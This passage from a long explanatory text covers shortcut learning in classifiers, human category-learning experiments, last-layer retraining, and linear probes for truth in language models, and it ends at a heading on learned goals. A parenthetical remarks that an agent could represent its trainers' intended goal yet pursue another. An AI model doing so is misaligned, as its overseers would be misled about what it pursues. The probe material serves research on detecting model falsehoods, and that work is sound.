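The formula for w partly explains the reversal. Within a class, the shortcut has a mean of 0.8B and a standard deviation of 0.6B, so its mean is 1.3 standard deviations from the midpoint, however large B is. The intended feature's mean is 6.7 standard deviations from the midpoint when its standard deviation is 0.15, but only 1.7 when its standard deviation is 0.6. The two features are then almost equally steady, so little in the formula favours the intended one.

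The shortcut's 90% reliability matters as much as the standard deviation of 0.15. The shortcut varies within each class only because it fails in one case out of ten. As it fails less often, that variance shrinks and its weight grows. Even with a standard deviation of 0.15 and unlimited data, the formula misclassifies a typical conflicting case once the shortcut fails in fewer than about one training example in 180. If the shortcut never fails, its variance is zero and its weight has no upper limit. The method would therefore treat a chest drain that appeared in every X-ray of a collapsed lung, and in no others, as the most reliable sign of a collapsed lung.

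The real tests don't fill this gap, because CelebA and Waterbirds both contain a few conflicting cases. The results mainly show that generative classifiers make better use of these rare cases. They are much weaker evidence about what happens when there are none, as with the wolves on snow.

Generative classifiers are also slow. Li and colleagues used 100 samples of noise for each of two classes, so classifying one face took 200 runs of a large network. They say this much computation is impractical at present. With a thousand classes and 250 runs for each, classifying one picture would take 250,000 runs.

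### What later tests found

Sudakov, Babenko and Baranchuk (2026), in *Revisiting Autoregressive Models for Generative Image Classification*, repeated three of the five tests with different networks, again training from scratch. They also tried autoregressive image models, which divide a picture into 256 pieces and predict them one at a time. Most such models predict the pieces in a fixed order, from top left to bottom right. Their own classifier uses a model that can predict them in any order, and averages its results over 20 random orders. These are the accuracies of their larger networks on shifted items, in per cent.

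| Test | Standard | Diffusion | Fixed order | Random orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 35.9 | 59.6 | 59.4 | 63.9 |
| FMoW | 14.0 | 27.4 | 18.9 | 27.3 |
| Camelyon | 53.8 | 52.5 | 50.1 | 76.3 |

The advantage of diffusion models reappeared on CelebA and FMoW but not on Camelyon. On Camelyon, the diffusion classifier labelled 99.5% of slides correctly at the three hospitals it had trained on, but did barely better than chance at the new one. Although it had modelled whole slides, it still relied on something specific to the training hospitals. The standard networks also did much worse than in the earlier study, so the type of network probably accounts for part of the difference.

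Random orders helped a great deal on Camelyon. Sudakov and colleagues observed that the classifier relied more on a few local details when it used a single order, and took in more of the object when it averaged over many. If so, the result depends on how a model describes a class, as well as on whether it does so at all. Their method also classified images up to 25 times faster than diffusion models.

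Kasa, Raavi and colleagues (2026) made a more direct challenge in *Generative vs Discriminative?*, a workshop paper from Amazon. They object that comparing linear discriminant analysis with logistic regression on artificial data is unfair. Linear discriminant analysis assumes bell-shaped classes, which is nearly how the researchers had made the data, and it calculates its weights directly from a formula, while logistic regression has to find them gradually. So they compared two small neural networks of almost equal size (17,410 and 18,440 weights), training both by gradient descent on similar data. The generative network did worse overall and on the worst group, and more data did not fully fix this. Adding irrelevant features lowered its accuracy almost to chance but barely affected the discriminative network.

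This result matters to anyone building such a classifier, but it doesn't show that modelling each class favours shortcuts in principle. The generative network described each feature by a bell curve, and if it had fitted these data perfectly, it would have given the same answers as linear discriminant analysis. Its failure must therefore come at least partly from a poor fit, unless linear discriminant analysis also does badly on data of this kind. Either way, a network that has to describe everything about a class can get many more things wrong than one that only has to find the boundary.

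The Amazon team also tested language models. They had an AI system rewrite film reviews in either young people's slang or mock Shakespearean English, with slang for 90% of the positive reviews and Shakespearean for 90% of the negative ones. Both the generative and the discriminative classifier scored about 90% overall. On the worst combination of style and opinion, the discriminative one got about 27% right and the generative one almost none.

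On CivilComments, their best generative classifier got 36.7% of the worst group right, while the same type of network with the marker at the end got 54.0%. This contradicts the earlier study by Li and colleagues, which found the marker at the end far worse.

The two teams selected their final models by different measures, which may explain some of their disagreement. One used a score that weights toxic and non-toxic comments equally, and the other used a score dominated by the non-toxic comments, which are far more numerous. A classifier that flags more comments will catch more toxic ones in every group but also wrongly flag more harmless ones. That would fit the earlier study's generative classifier, which scored high on the worst group but had an overall accuracy of only 79.8%.

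The smallest generative model in the Amazon study got 0% of the worst group right. Its other scores, 88.6% accuracy and an F1 score of 0.833, are what a system would get by labelling every comment non-toxic. It seems to have learned no rule, so its 0% score isn't evidence about shortcuts. The larger models did learn something, but they differ in design and pretraining, and the team trained its language models with only one random seed. Kasa and colleagues accept that these comparisons can't establish a cause. Their more modest conclusion, that a generative classifier is not automatically safe from shortcuts, is well supported, especially by the diffusion model's result on Camelyon.

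### Is a model of dogs the concept of a dog?

A generative classifier that models each class separately is, in one respect, closer to a concept than a separating rule is, because its model of dogs depends only on the examples of dogs and not on the other classes.

*Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier* (Chen, Inouye and Gao, 2025) reports that a generative classifier based on an autoregressive image model can learn new classes without revisiting examples of the old ones. Discriminative networks often need those examples, because a new class can require new boundaries everywhere.

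However, these classifiers still decide by comparing classes. In the linear discriminant analysis example, a typical member of the first class scores about 107. An item at (+10, +30) is unlike either class, yet it scores 1,069 because it is even less like the second class than the first. The class models contain enough information to detect that the item fits neither class, but the comparison discards that information.

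For the same reason, high accuracy doesn't prove that the descriptions are good. Li and colleagues saw a diffusion model reach 90% accuracy on CelebA while still producing faces with obvious defects. They point out that mixing each class's model with a large share of the same unrelated model would leave every decision unchanged, because the added part cancels out of the comparison. But almost all the pictures generated by the mixed models would be of something else.

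A classifier could accept as a dog anything that its model of dogs makes probable enough, without comparing classes. The naive Bayes model from the village gives a small black dog a probability of 0.77, a white poodle 0.070 and a black rock 0.006. A threshold of 0.05 would accept both dogs and reject the rock. It would also accept a black toy dog with real fur, whose probability is 11/12 × 11/12 × 1/12, or 0.070, exactly the same as the poodle's.

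The model treats a white dog and a motionless one as equally unusual, because all ten dogs in the village were black and all ten moved. Its description of those dogs is correct. A fuller description of them would not help separate the two cases, because the missing information is about other animals and toys.

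## How people extend categories they learned in different ways

Adults, unlike the naive Bayes model from the village, already know a lot about other animals, so whether they call a white poodle a dog reveals little about what they learned from ten black dogs. Psychologists therefore often invent categories. They train several groups on the same items, using a different task for each group, then compare how the groups respond to new items. Since everyone has seen the same examples, any reliable difference should come from how they learned.

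In the usual task, a participant sees an item, guesses which of two categories it belongs to, and finds out whether the guess was right. The task continues until the participant makes few mistakes or time runs out. Hampton (2024), in *Varieties of Natural Concepts*, reports that some people test one possible rule after another, others memorise particular items and classify others by their resemblance to these, and some never learn the categories at all. Hampton also mentions pigeons that, after long training, detected cancerous tissue about as well as human pathologists, presumably without knowing that cancer is a disease.

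### Sorting items and filling in their features

*Category Learning by Inference and Classification* (Yamauchi and Markman, 1998) used figures that varied in form, size, colour and position. Each feature had two values, written here as 1 and 0. Category A contained 1110, 1101, 1011 and 0111, and category B contained 0001, 0010, 0100 and 1000. Any single feature gives the right category for only six of the eight figures, but a majority vote of any three features is always right.

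One group of 24 people classified the figures. Another 24 saw a figure's category and three of its features, and inferred the missing one. After feedback, both groups had the same information about each figure. The inference group needed an average of 6.5 blocks of trials to learn the categories, compared with 12.3 for the classification group, excluding three people who never reached the required accuracy. People who did both tasks learned more efficiently if they started with inference.

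Yamauchi and Markman proposed that inference teaches people what a typical member of each category is like (here 1111 for A and 0000 for B), while classification teaches them how the categories differ. Morgan and Johansen (2020) cite a 2002 experiment by Anderson, Ross and Chin-Parker in support of this explanation. In that experiment, inference learners were better than classification learners at naming the category from a single feature, but worse when they saw all the features. So inference training didn't simply give people better knowledge of the categories.

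Learning by inference can also be much slower than learning by classification. In 2002, Yamauchi, Markman and Bradley Love tested categories with no useful typical member. Category A was 1111, 1100 and 0011, and category B was 1101, 0110 and 1000. The most common value of each feature in B gives 1100, which belongs to A. Learners took 10.4 blocks by classification and 27.4 by inference, close to the experiment's limit of 30.

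The 1998 result is harder to interpret because the experimenters never asked the inference group about a figure's odd feature, such as the final 0 in 1110. The correct answer was therefore always 1 for category A and always 0 for category B, so a participant could ignore the rest of the figure and answer from the category's name. When Mark Johansen and John Kruschke varied the questions in 2005, they found that simple rules for predicting a feature from the category's name explained people's later answers better than knowledge of a typical member did.

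In *More than one kind of inference*, Sweller and Hayes (2010) ran three experiments in which some inference learners had to supply atypical features as well as typical ones. These people learned both kinds, as did people who classified. Only people who had been asked about typical features alone concentrated on those, so inference training has its own shortcut, which people seem to take when the questions allow it.

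Two earlier experiments give a stronger reason to distrust classification training. In *The use of exemplar information in classification-based and inference-based category learning* (1996), Yamauchi and Markman drew each feature either the same way every time or in several versions, so that "round head" could be any of four slightly different round heads. In the time allowed, 7 of 24 classification learners failed to learn the categories when the drawings were fixed, and 23 of 24 failed when they varied. More than 85% of inference learners succeeded in either case.

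More than 85% of a third group, who spent half their trials classifying and half inferring, also succeeded. Classifying evidently did no harm as long as people also did something else. The researchers concluded that classification learners rely heavily on memorising particular items, which becomes very difficult when no two items look alike. Real dogs vary at least as much as the drawings did, and children do more than guess "dog" or "not dog" when they learn about them. However, the people who failed did so at learning the training items, so their results don't show how people who had succeeded would have extended the categories.

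### When the same categories need a new distinction

Aaron Hoffman and Bob Rehder tested something closer to Armstrong's thesis in *The Costs of Supervised Classification* (2010). Their participants learned categories either by classifying items or by inferring missing features, and then had to make distinctions they had not been trained to make. This is like learning to tell dogs from bushes and then having to tell dogs from black cats.

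In both experiments, the classification learners were worse at the new distinctions. The researchers recorded where people looked and found that classification learners had looked at fewer features during training, so they knew less about the rest. They had also learned to ignore features that didn't help, and were slow to look at them again when the task changed.

This is probably the best experimental evidence that the thesis applies to people. The classification learners had learned the original distinction, but their training prepared them badly for a different one. The networks that stopped learning about trucks once they could sort the pictures by a digit had a similar problem, although the cause in people is attention rather than a shrinking gradient.

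The disadvantage depends on how much the original task requires people to notice. Classification learners in Sweller and Hayes's experiments did pick up atypical features. People have to look at several features when no single one is enough, as with the figures in categories A and B, but they have less reason to when one feature can solve the task.

People sometimes sort things by a single feature even when nobody rewards them for it. In 1987, Douglas Medin and colleagues asked participants to sort cartoon animals into two equal piles. The animals varied in head shape, number of legs, markings and tail length, and formed two natural families whose members shared most features. Most participants ignored the families and sorted by one feature, for example by putting all the animals with round heads together.

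Dorrit Billman and James Knutson (1996) told people they were in a study of visual memory and showed them imaginary animals, without asking them to sort the animals. People later chose which of two new animals was more like the ones they had seen. They chose the animal that kept an original pairing of features 73% of the time if several features had gone together and 62% if only two had, compared with 50% for guessing. A second experiment, which controlled for the number of pairings, gave 77% and 66%. So people can learn a cluster of related features when they are just looking, even though they may use only one of those features when sorting things into two piles.

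### Between a tight category and a spread-out one

How much a category varies should matter more to generative learners than to discriminative ones. In *Effects of generative and discriminative learning on use of category variability*, Hsu and Griffiths (2010) tried to make people learn in one way or the other, then tested them on items in the gap between two categories.

The items were vertical lines. Those in category A were similar in length, at 110, 120, 130, 140 and 150 pixels, while those in category B varied more, at 300, 375, 450, 525 and 600 pixels. A 200-pixel line is 70 pixels from A's average and 250 from B's, so someone who goes by distance would put it in A. But the lengths have a standard deviation of about 14 pixels in A and 106 in B, so the line is about 5 standard deviations from A's average and 2.4 from B's. Someone who takes the spread into account would therefore put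 it in B.

Twenty-four students, 12 in each condition, learned that the lines were signs made by two alien tribes. The generative group saw an alien from one of the tribes appear first and then produce a sign. In the tests, they had to say which alien was more likely to have produced a new sign. The discriminative group saw the sign first, and a single alien translator then reported which tribe it belonged to. In the tests, they had to say which tribe a new sign belonged to.

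The generative group put the in-between lines into the spread-out category more often, as the researchers had predicted. The overall difference was statistically significant (p < 0.05). At individual lengths, it was significant only for 216 and 233 pixels, and if the researchers tested all eight lengths in the gap, neither result would remain significant after a strict correction for multiple tests. The generative group still favoured the spread-out category less than a generative model did. Hsu and Griffiths suggest that long lines may look less varied than their lengths in pixels imply, or that some of these students did not learn generatively.

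Another possible explanation is that the two groups answered different questions in the test. The question "Which alien was more likely to have produced this sign?" may itself lead people to think about variation, so both groups could have learned the same thing and used it differently. Asking both groups both questions would help to separate these explanations. The training was also very short, with 100 lines shown for about two seconds each, or less than five minutes in all.

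Other experiments have not always found a preference for the spread-out category. People who see the items one at a time may put the middle item in the tighter category, and change their answers only when the experimenters make the difference in spread more obvious. The effect therefore seems to depend on whether people notice the difference in spread.

Lance Rips made a similar comparison using familiar objects in *Similarity, Typicality, and Categorization* (1989). He asked people for the size of the largest US quarter and the smallest pizza they could think of. He then told other participants about a round object whose diameter was halfway between the two, about three inches. They said it was more similar to a quarter but more likely to be a pizza. They knew that pizzas come in many sizes and that the mint makes all quarters the same size, which gave them a reason to rule out a three-inch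 quarter, whereas five examples of a short line give people no such reason to rule out other lengths.

Edward Smith and Steven Sloman repeated the experiment in 1994. They found that participants' category choices differed from their similarity judgments only when participants had to think aloud as they decided. So people may have the relevant knowledge and still not use it for a quick answer.

### Animals that change their appearance

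Rips also wrote stories in which similarity and category membership diverge more sharply. In one, a birdlike creature is exposed to hazardous chemicals and comes to look and behave like an insect, but later has normal birdlike offspring. Participants judged the creature more similar to an insect but more likely to be a bird. A rule based on its appearance would have classified it as an insect.

Frank Keil's *Concepts, Kinds, and Cognitive Development* (1989) describes the same sort of test with children. In the best-known story, doctors take a raccoon, dye its fur black with a white stripe, and put a sac of smelly stuff inside it. The children see a picture of the result, which looks just like a skunk, and say which animal it is. Most children of about five said it was a skunk. Most nine-year-olds said it was still a raccoon, and seven-year-olds were in between.

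In another of Keil's stories, someone turned a coffee pot into a bird feeder, and children of all ages accepted that it was now a bird feeder. This helps rule out the idea that the older children just believed nothing ever changes category. The youngest children didn't accept every change of appearance as a change of category, either. They denied that doctors could turn a porcupine into a cactus, and they didn't think an animal in a costume had become a different animal.

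In 1991, Susan Gelman and Henry Wellman found that even four- and five-year-olds could look past appearances when the question was simpler. They asked, for example, whether a dog would still be a dog without its blood and bones, and whether it would still be one without its fur. The children thought losing the insides mattered more.

These studies show that people can classify an animal by something they know about it, such as its parents or insides, instead of its appearance. The source of the older children's knowledge is less clear. Hampton thinks that people usually learn experts' concepts, such as the idea that whales and bats are both mammals, through explicit teaching. The nine-year-olds had been at school for several years, so somebody may have taught them the rule that an operation can't change an animal's species. If so, they weren't working out how to extend "raccoon" from the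 raccoons they had seen.

Adults are also less consistent than Rips's averages suggest. In 2007, Hampton, Zachary Estes and Sabrina Simmons repeated his experiment with transformed animals and found the same split on average, but individuals differed systematically in how they decided. When separate groups rated the changed animal's typicality and its category membership, the split disappeared, and few people stuck to the original category. Some of Rips's effect may therefore arise because people who are asked both questions assume the answers should differ.

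In *Précis of Doing without Concepts* (2010), Edouard Machery suggests a way to tell whether conflicting beliefs belong to one concept or two. Someone might believe that grandmothers have grey hair and that they are mothers of parents. These beliefs conflict when a grandmother looks young, but most people would give up the first and keep the second, so Machery counts both as parts of one concept, with grey hair as a rule of thumb. If a person found two conflicting judgements equally authoritative, he would say they had two concepts. By this test, somebody who drops "small and black" as soon as a white poodle appears had only been using it as a rule of thumb. If somebody is torn about the creature that now looks like an insect, they may have more than one concept of "bird", and so no single concept to extend.

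### Learning how categories vary

Invented figures and lines keep background knowledge out of an experiment, which makes the groups easier to compare. But background knowledge is supposed to let people extend "dog" to a white poodle. A student who has spent a few minutes with category A doesn't know whether colour should matter in things of that kind, and is in some ways closer to an untrained network than to a child who has a dog. Rips and Keil let participants use background knowledge, but they didn't train anyone, so their results can't show how people acquired it.

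Linda Smith and colleagues (2002) trained children who were still learning to extend names by shape. Once a week for seven weeks, a small group of 17-month-olds played with objects from four invented categories. Objects with the same name had the same shape but differed in properties such as colour and material. The experimenters then showed the children a new object, named it, and asked which other objects had that name. The trained children chose objects of the same shape, which children of that age don't usually do reliably. An untrained group did not. The trained children also learned object names faster outside the laboratory.

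The trained children must have learned from the four earlier categories that shape matters and colour doesn't, because they couldn't have learned this from a single new object. This is direct evidence, though from few children, that practice with some categories changes how people extend another one.

The rule they learned was still fairly crude. It would classify the white poodle as a dog and exclude most black rocks, but it would also include a toy dog. Small children do call toy dogs "dogs", but so do their parents, who know the toys aren't real dogs.

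## Networks that represent the concept but do not use it in their output

A classifier can contain more information than its output reveals, much as parents know more about a toy than the word "dog" suggests. If a network labels a water bird on land as a land bird, it may have no useful information about the bird, or it may have plenty and give the background more weight. Researchers can therefore ask whether the intended feature is present in a network's internal activity and, separately, whether the output depends on it. (An agent could likewise represent the goal its trainers intended and pursue a different one.)

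A network turns a picture into a score through a series of layers, each of which computes a list of numbers called activations. The pixels already contain all the information about the bird, so researchers usually count a feature as present in a layer only if a simple rule, normally a weighted sum of that layer's activations, can detect it. They call such a rule a linear probe.

### Retraining only the last layer

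The last layer of a typical image classifier computes a weighted sum of the features from the earlier layers. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested whether networks that follow shortcuts have poor features or only poor weights in this last layer. Their method has four steps.

1. They train a network in the usual way, on data that contain the shortcut.
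2. They discard the last layer and keep the rest of the network fixed.
3. They take a smaller set of held-out examples in which every combination is equally common, so that water birds appear over land as often as over water.
4. They fit a new last layer to these examples by logistic regression.

The table shows percentage accuracy before and after retraining. In MultiNLI, the only test not yet introduced, the task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it or does neither. The shortcut is to rely on words like "never", which often appear in contradictions.

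| Test | Worst group before | Worst group after | Overall before | Overall after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 | 92.9 | 98.1 | 94.2 |
| CelebA | 46.9 | 88.3 | 95.3 | 91.3 |
| MultiNLI | 65.9 | 74.7 | 82.8 | 82.1 |
| CivilComments | 55.6 | 70.1 | 92.1 | 87.2 |

Since only the last layer changed, the earlier layers must already have contained the information that the new weights use. The results roughly match those of Group DRO, a leading method that trains the entire network to do well on its worst-performing group and requires a group label for every training example. Overall accuracy fell on all four tests, which is unsurprising because a shortcut helps with examples that resemble the training data.

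The method depends on the balanced examples, which include many conflicting cases with the correct labels. These labels determine which feature the new layer will favour. If the researchers had labelled the same pictures by background, they would have got a background detector. So the network contained a good feature for telling birds apart, but nothing in it indicated that this was the feature its trainers wanted.

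### When the training data contain no conflicting cases

Kirichenko and colleagues also trained a network on a version of Waterbirds in which every water bird was over water and every land bird over land. On the ordinary test pictures, it classified only 38.4% of the worst group correctly. When the researchers replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, the same network, with its original last layer, classified 94% of the worst group correctly.

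The network's output therefore did depend on the bird, but the background outweighed it. The network's score for a picture was close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. The maximum-margin rule in the earlier example failed in the same way.

This network was pretrained on ImageNet, which contains many pictures of birds. Its features for birds could have come from that pretraining, in which case the result is weak evidence about what a network learns from completely correlated data.

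A better test uses networks without pretraining. Kirichenko and colleagues trained such networks on image pairs like those used by Shah and colleagues, with a handwritten 0 or 1 above a more complex picture. When the digit agreed with the label in every training example, the networks predicted the label from the digit and had 0% accuracy on the worst group. A new last layer could still identify the lower picture with high accuracy if it showed another handwritten digit or a piece of clothing, but not if it showed a car or a truck. When the digit agreed with the label in only 99% of the training examples, a new last layer could easily identify even cars and trucks.

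Shah's conclusion that networks ignore the complex feature is therefore right about their output, but their activations often still represent it. The activations may also lack the intended feature when it is completely correlated with the shortcut in training and much harder to learn, because learning it would then do little to reduce the training loss.

Retraining the last layer only partly reduced the preference for texture over shape. When shape and texture conflicted, a standard ImageNet network classified 21.4% of pictures by shape. This rose to 34.0% after its last layer was retrained on images without their original texture, and a network trained entirely on such images reached 81.4%. Retraining the last layer can change how much weight each feature gets, but it cannot add features that the earlier layers do not compute.

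### What later studies confirmed

*Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) repeated the Waterbirds experiment and raised accuracy on the worst group from 72.9% to 92.6%. It then tried the method on photos of skin lesions. In the training photos, 46% of the benign lesions had a coloured patch stuck to the skin nearby and none of the malignant ones did, so the researchers had to paste patches onto photos of malignant lesions to create the missing group.

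Retraining raised accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch from 64.4% to 85.8%, but lowered accuracy on benign lesions without a patch from 94.3% to 77.7%. The average of the two rose only from 79.3% to 81.8%, so for photos without patches the main effect was fewer missed cancers and more false alarms. A general shift towards classifying photos as malignant would produce this result. The balanced data would encourage such a shift, because the original training set had more than seven benign photos for every malignant one.

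The patches do not seem to have caused the missed cancers. The original network correctly classified 65.0% of the malignant lesions with pasted patches, about the same percentage as for those without patches. This experiment is therefore weaker evidence about shortcuts than the bird experiment, although a clinic might still prefer the retrained network.

Le and colleagues also examined individual units. Some responded to the lesion and others to the patch, and retraining the last layer could keep the lesion units and drop the patch units. A third kind responded to the lesion when there was no patch and to the patch when there was one. The retrained layer kept some of these units, and no choice of weights in that layer can separate a unit's response to the lesion from its response to the patch.

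Researchers later found, surprisingly, that retraining improved the worst group even when the held-out examples were as unbalanced as the training data. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) attributes the benefit mainly to better balance between the groups in the held-out data. The researchers had first suspected that retraining corrected a side effect of long training. They also found that two recent variants of the method that need no group labels balance the groups implicitly. This agrees with the simpler view that labelled conflicting cases produce most of the improvement.

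### Separating two classes and finding where they differ

Kirichenko and colleagues could recover the intended feature because they could use their balanced set to check whether they had found it. Without such a set, researchers often train a probe on ordinary examples and assume that its weights point to the concept. Neuroscientists had made the same assumption when analysing brain scans, and *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) showed why it can fail.

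Suppose two sensors record a patient's brain activity. The signal of interest, s, is +1 when the patient imagines moving one hand and −1 when the patient imagines moving the other. The heartbeat adds noise, n, which averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1. Only the first sensor picks up the signal, but both pick up the heartbeat:

x₁ = s + n

x₂ = n

Subtracting the second reading from the first gives s, so the weights w = (1, −1) separate the two conditions perfectly. The two weights are equal in size, although the second sensor records nothing about the hands. A surgeon who took the weights as a map of where the signal is would wrongly conclude that the second sensor picks it up.

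Haufe and colleagues call w a filter. A filter has to strengthen the signal and also cancel the noise, and the weights alone don't reveal which of these jobs each sensor is doing. To find out where the signal shows up, the researchers calculate what they call a pattern:

a = Σw

The matrix Σ records how much each reading varies and how the readings vary together. Here x₁ has a variance of 2 (1 from the signal and 1 from the noise), x₂ has a variance of 1, and their covariance is 1. The first entry of the pattern is 2 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 1, and the second is 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0. The pattern is therefore (1, 0), which matches the fact that only the first sensor carries the signal. It points in the same direction as the difference between the average readings in the two conditions, (+1, 0) and (−1, 0).

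The pattern describes the signal better than the filter does but classifies worse. The filter makes no mistakes, whereas a classifier based on the pattern uses only x₁ and is wrong whenever the noise outweighs the signal, which happens 15.9% of the time.

Now suppose the sensors move to a new environment where their noises are independent. The filter subtracts noise that no longer matches, which adds to the disturbance instead of removing it. Its error rate rises from 0 to 24.0%, while the pattern's stays at 15.9%. The table shows how both rules perform as the correlation between the two noises falls.

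| Correlation between the noises | Errors of the filter (1, −1) | Errors of the pattern (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 15.9% |
| 0.9 | 1.3% | 15.9% |
| 0.5 | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 0 | 24.0% | 15.9% |
| −0.5 | 28.2% | 15.9% |

The filter works perfectly only because both sensors pick up the same noise in its first environment, much as "small and black" works only where there are no black rocks. But the pattern doesn't always do better in a new environment. The filter still makes fewer mistakes as long as the correlation between the two sensors' noise stays above 0.5. If both sensors pick up the same noise but it becomes three times as strong, the filter still makes no mistakes, while the pattern errs 36.9% of the time.

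The pattern also does not exclude shortcuts. In the earlier example with classes centred on (+1, +3) and (−1, −3), the difference between the averages is (2, 6), the same direction as the maximum-margin rule. A difference of averages leaves out features unrelated to the label, such as the heartbeat, but keeps every feature correlated with it, including the shortcut in that example.

### Concept vectors in image classifiers

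The same problem arises with concept activation vectors, which are directions in a network's activations that correspond to concepts people can name. Researchers usually find one by training a linear classifier to separate pictures with the concept from pictures without it, then taking the classifier's weights as the direction. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, compared these weights with the pattern, which for two classes is the difference between their average activations.

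To find the true direction, they added features to pictures, such as a timestamp on a photo of a skin lesion, and compared the activations for the same picture with and without the added feature. In every layer they tested, the difference of averages was closer to the true direction, while the classifier's weights were better at separating pictures with and without the concept. We would expect both results from Haufe's example.

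Researchers can use a concept vector to test whether a network's output depends on a concept. They shift the activations slightly in the vector's direction and check whether the output changes. This test may give the wrong answer if the direction is wrong. Pahde and colleagues tried it on artificial birds whose class was determined by a single body part, so a successful network had to use that part. For two of three network designs, the direction computed from the difference of averages gave the highest possible score for dependence, while directions taken from the classifiers' weights gave scores that were too low. All the methods gave the right answer for the third design.

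They also used the vectors to remove shortcuts, by further training a network with a penalty for depending on the unwanted direction. One network had learned to treat timestamps as a sign of melanoma. Its accuracy on photos that all had timestamps was 54% before correction, 73% after a correction based on the difference of averages, and at most 60% after corrections based on classifiers. But the difference-of-averages correction also reduced its accuracy on clean photos from 84% to 76%. When the shortcut was the brightness of an X-ray, the same network did better with logistic-regression weights, reaching 74% accuracy against 67% with the difference of averages. For real sticking plasters in the skin photos, the difference of averages had no advantage in accuracy for that network.

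The difference of averages is probably the better choice for finding or changing what a network represents, but it is not reliably better. Pahde and colleagues suggest that a classifier's weights may be better for detecting whether a concept is present.

### Directions for truth in language models

Language models sometimes produce false statements even when other evidence suggests that they have the right information. A probe that detects truth in a model's activations could help catch these cases. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found that some earlier probes, which had looked promising, failed on statements containing "not". This suggested that the probes had learned something that was only correlated with truth in the training data.

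In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) studied this with simple statements such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan" and three LLaMA-2 models, with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights. They recorded the activations around the end of each statement and compared logistic regression with the difference between the average activations for true and false statements. Like Haufe, they objected that logistic regression tilts away from the direction of truth to cancel an unrelated feature when the two directions are not perpendicular.

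They used this tilt for new statements from the training source, multiplying the difference of averages by Σ⁻¹ to turn it back into a filter. For statements from other sources, they used the difference unchanged. The correction relies on knowing how the activations vary, which can change with the source.

The two probes were about equally accurate on unfamiliar types of statement for the two larger models, but logistic regression was more accurate for the smallest. The difference of averages therefore had no general advantage on such statements, although there are theoretical reasons to think it might.

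The two methods differed much more when the researchers tried to change the models' answers. They gave a model false translations of Spanish words, added each method's supposed direction of truth to its activations, and measured how far it moved towards answering "true". This also tested the directions on a new subject, since the researchers had found them using statements about cities. A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means that the model called the false statements true as confidently as it did true ones. In the model with 13 billion weights, the logistic-regression direction scored 0.13 and the difference of averages 0.77. When the researchers tried to change answers from true to false, the scores were 0.19 and 0.90.

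The gap was much smaller in the largest model. For changing false to true, the difference of averages scored 0.58 and logistic regression scored 0.55. For changing true to false, they scored 0.89 and 0.99 respectively.

One of their controls makes these results harder to interpret. They also derived directions from text that was unrelated to truth and differed only in how predictable its last word was. As truth detectors, these directions did worse than chance on some of the sets of statements. Yet in the middle-sized model, the difference-of-averages direction from this text scored 0.70 for changing false to true, far above the logistic-regression direction for truth. This may be because true statements in the Spanish data were usually also the predictable ones. Changing a model's answers with a direction therefore shows that the direction affects the output, but not that it corresponds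 to truth.

### Recent tests on unfamiliar data

How well a probe generalises depends heavily on the layer it uses. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained logistic probes on plain statements about cities at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. They measured AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random true statement higher than a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5. From the fourth layer on, the probes were almost perfect on new plain statements. But on statements with "not", the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC close to 0, so they ranked nearly every false statement above the true ones.

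To score that low, the early probes must have followed a consistent rule. They probably detected something like whether the city and the country belong together, which is true of "Paris is in France" and also of "Paris is not in France". Probes from the middle layers handled both kinds of statement. Using a difference of averages would not have fixed the early probes, because Marks and Tegmark had found that plain and negated statements separate in opposite directions in the early layers of a LLaMA-2 model. The network has not yet computed the intended feature in those layers.

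According to Poulis and colleagues, even in the later layers the truth probes work mainly for recalled facts and fail when the model has to work out intermediate results, such as how many of five cities are in Germany. Asking the model to judge whether a statement was correct improved generalisation on factual questions.

*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) compared the two kinds of probe on medical facts. The researchers trained them on textbook prose and tested them on the same held-out facts in other styles. The two performed similarly except on clinical notes, which are full of abbreviations and look least like a textbook. There, the difference of averages did better in all four models, by an average of 0.07 in AUROC. The researchers think logistic regression probably fitted the textbook style too closely. This matches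 what we would expect from Haufe's example when the style changes a lot, but the evidence comes from only one type of text.

Two probes can also be equally accurate and still point in different directions. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) sorted a medical language model's failures into three kinds using the model's activations. Trained probes were 51.2% accurate and directions based on contrasts between the kinds were 51.5% accurate, compared with about 35% for a random control. The two sets of directions differed considerably, so their accuracy was not enough to decide which set, if either, to use to correct the model.

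Two probes can also give similar answers despite a large angle between them. Activations have thousands of dimensions, and probes can differ greatly along those that hardly vary in the data without giving different answers. In simulations reported in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), the ordinary angle between a probe from the old environment and one from the new environment poorly predicted how well the old probe would do on new data. A measure that accounts for how the activations vary explained at least 95.7% of the variation in performance. However, calculating this measure requires labels from the new environment to train the second probe.

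A probe that fails in a new environment has often been trained without labels from it. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) studied probes that predict whether a language model's own answer is correct. They performed worse on different tasks, especially those with long answers. New probes trained on those tasks could still do well, so the activations still contained the information, but its relation to correctness had changed. A feature can therefore be present in both environments even when a rule that finds it in one fails in the other.

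A probe's score can fall on unfamiliar data because the network represents the concept less well or because the data contain less information about it. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) used networks trained on a statistical problem whose best possible solution the researchers could calculate. On unfamiliar data, a probe for one of the problem's hidden quantities explained 40% of its variation, down from 64%, and either cause could account for the drop. The networks' own predictions did get worse, from within 3% of the lowest achievable error to more than twice that error, but this comparison measures their output and doesn't settle what their activations still contained.

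## Learned goals that pick out the wrong target in new environments

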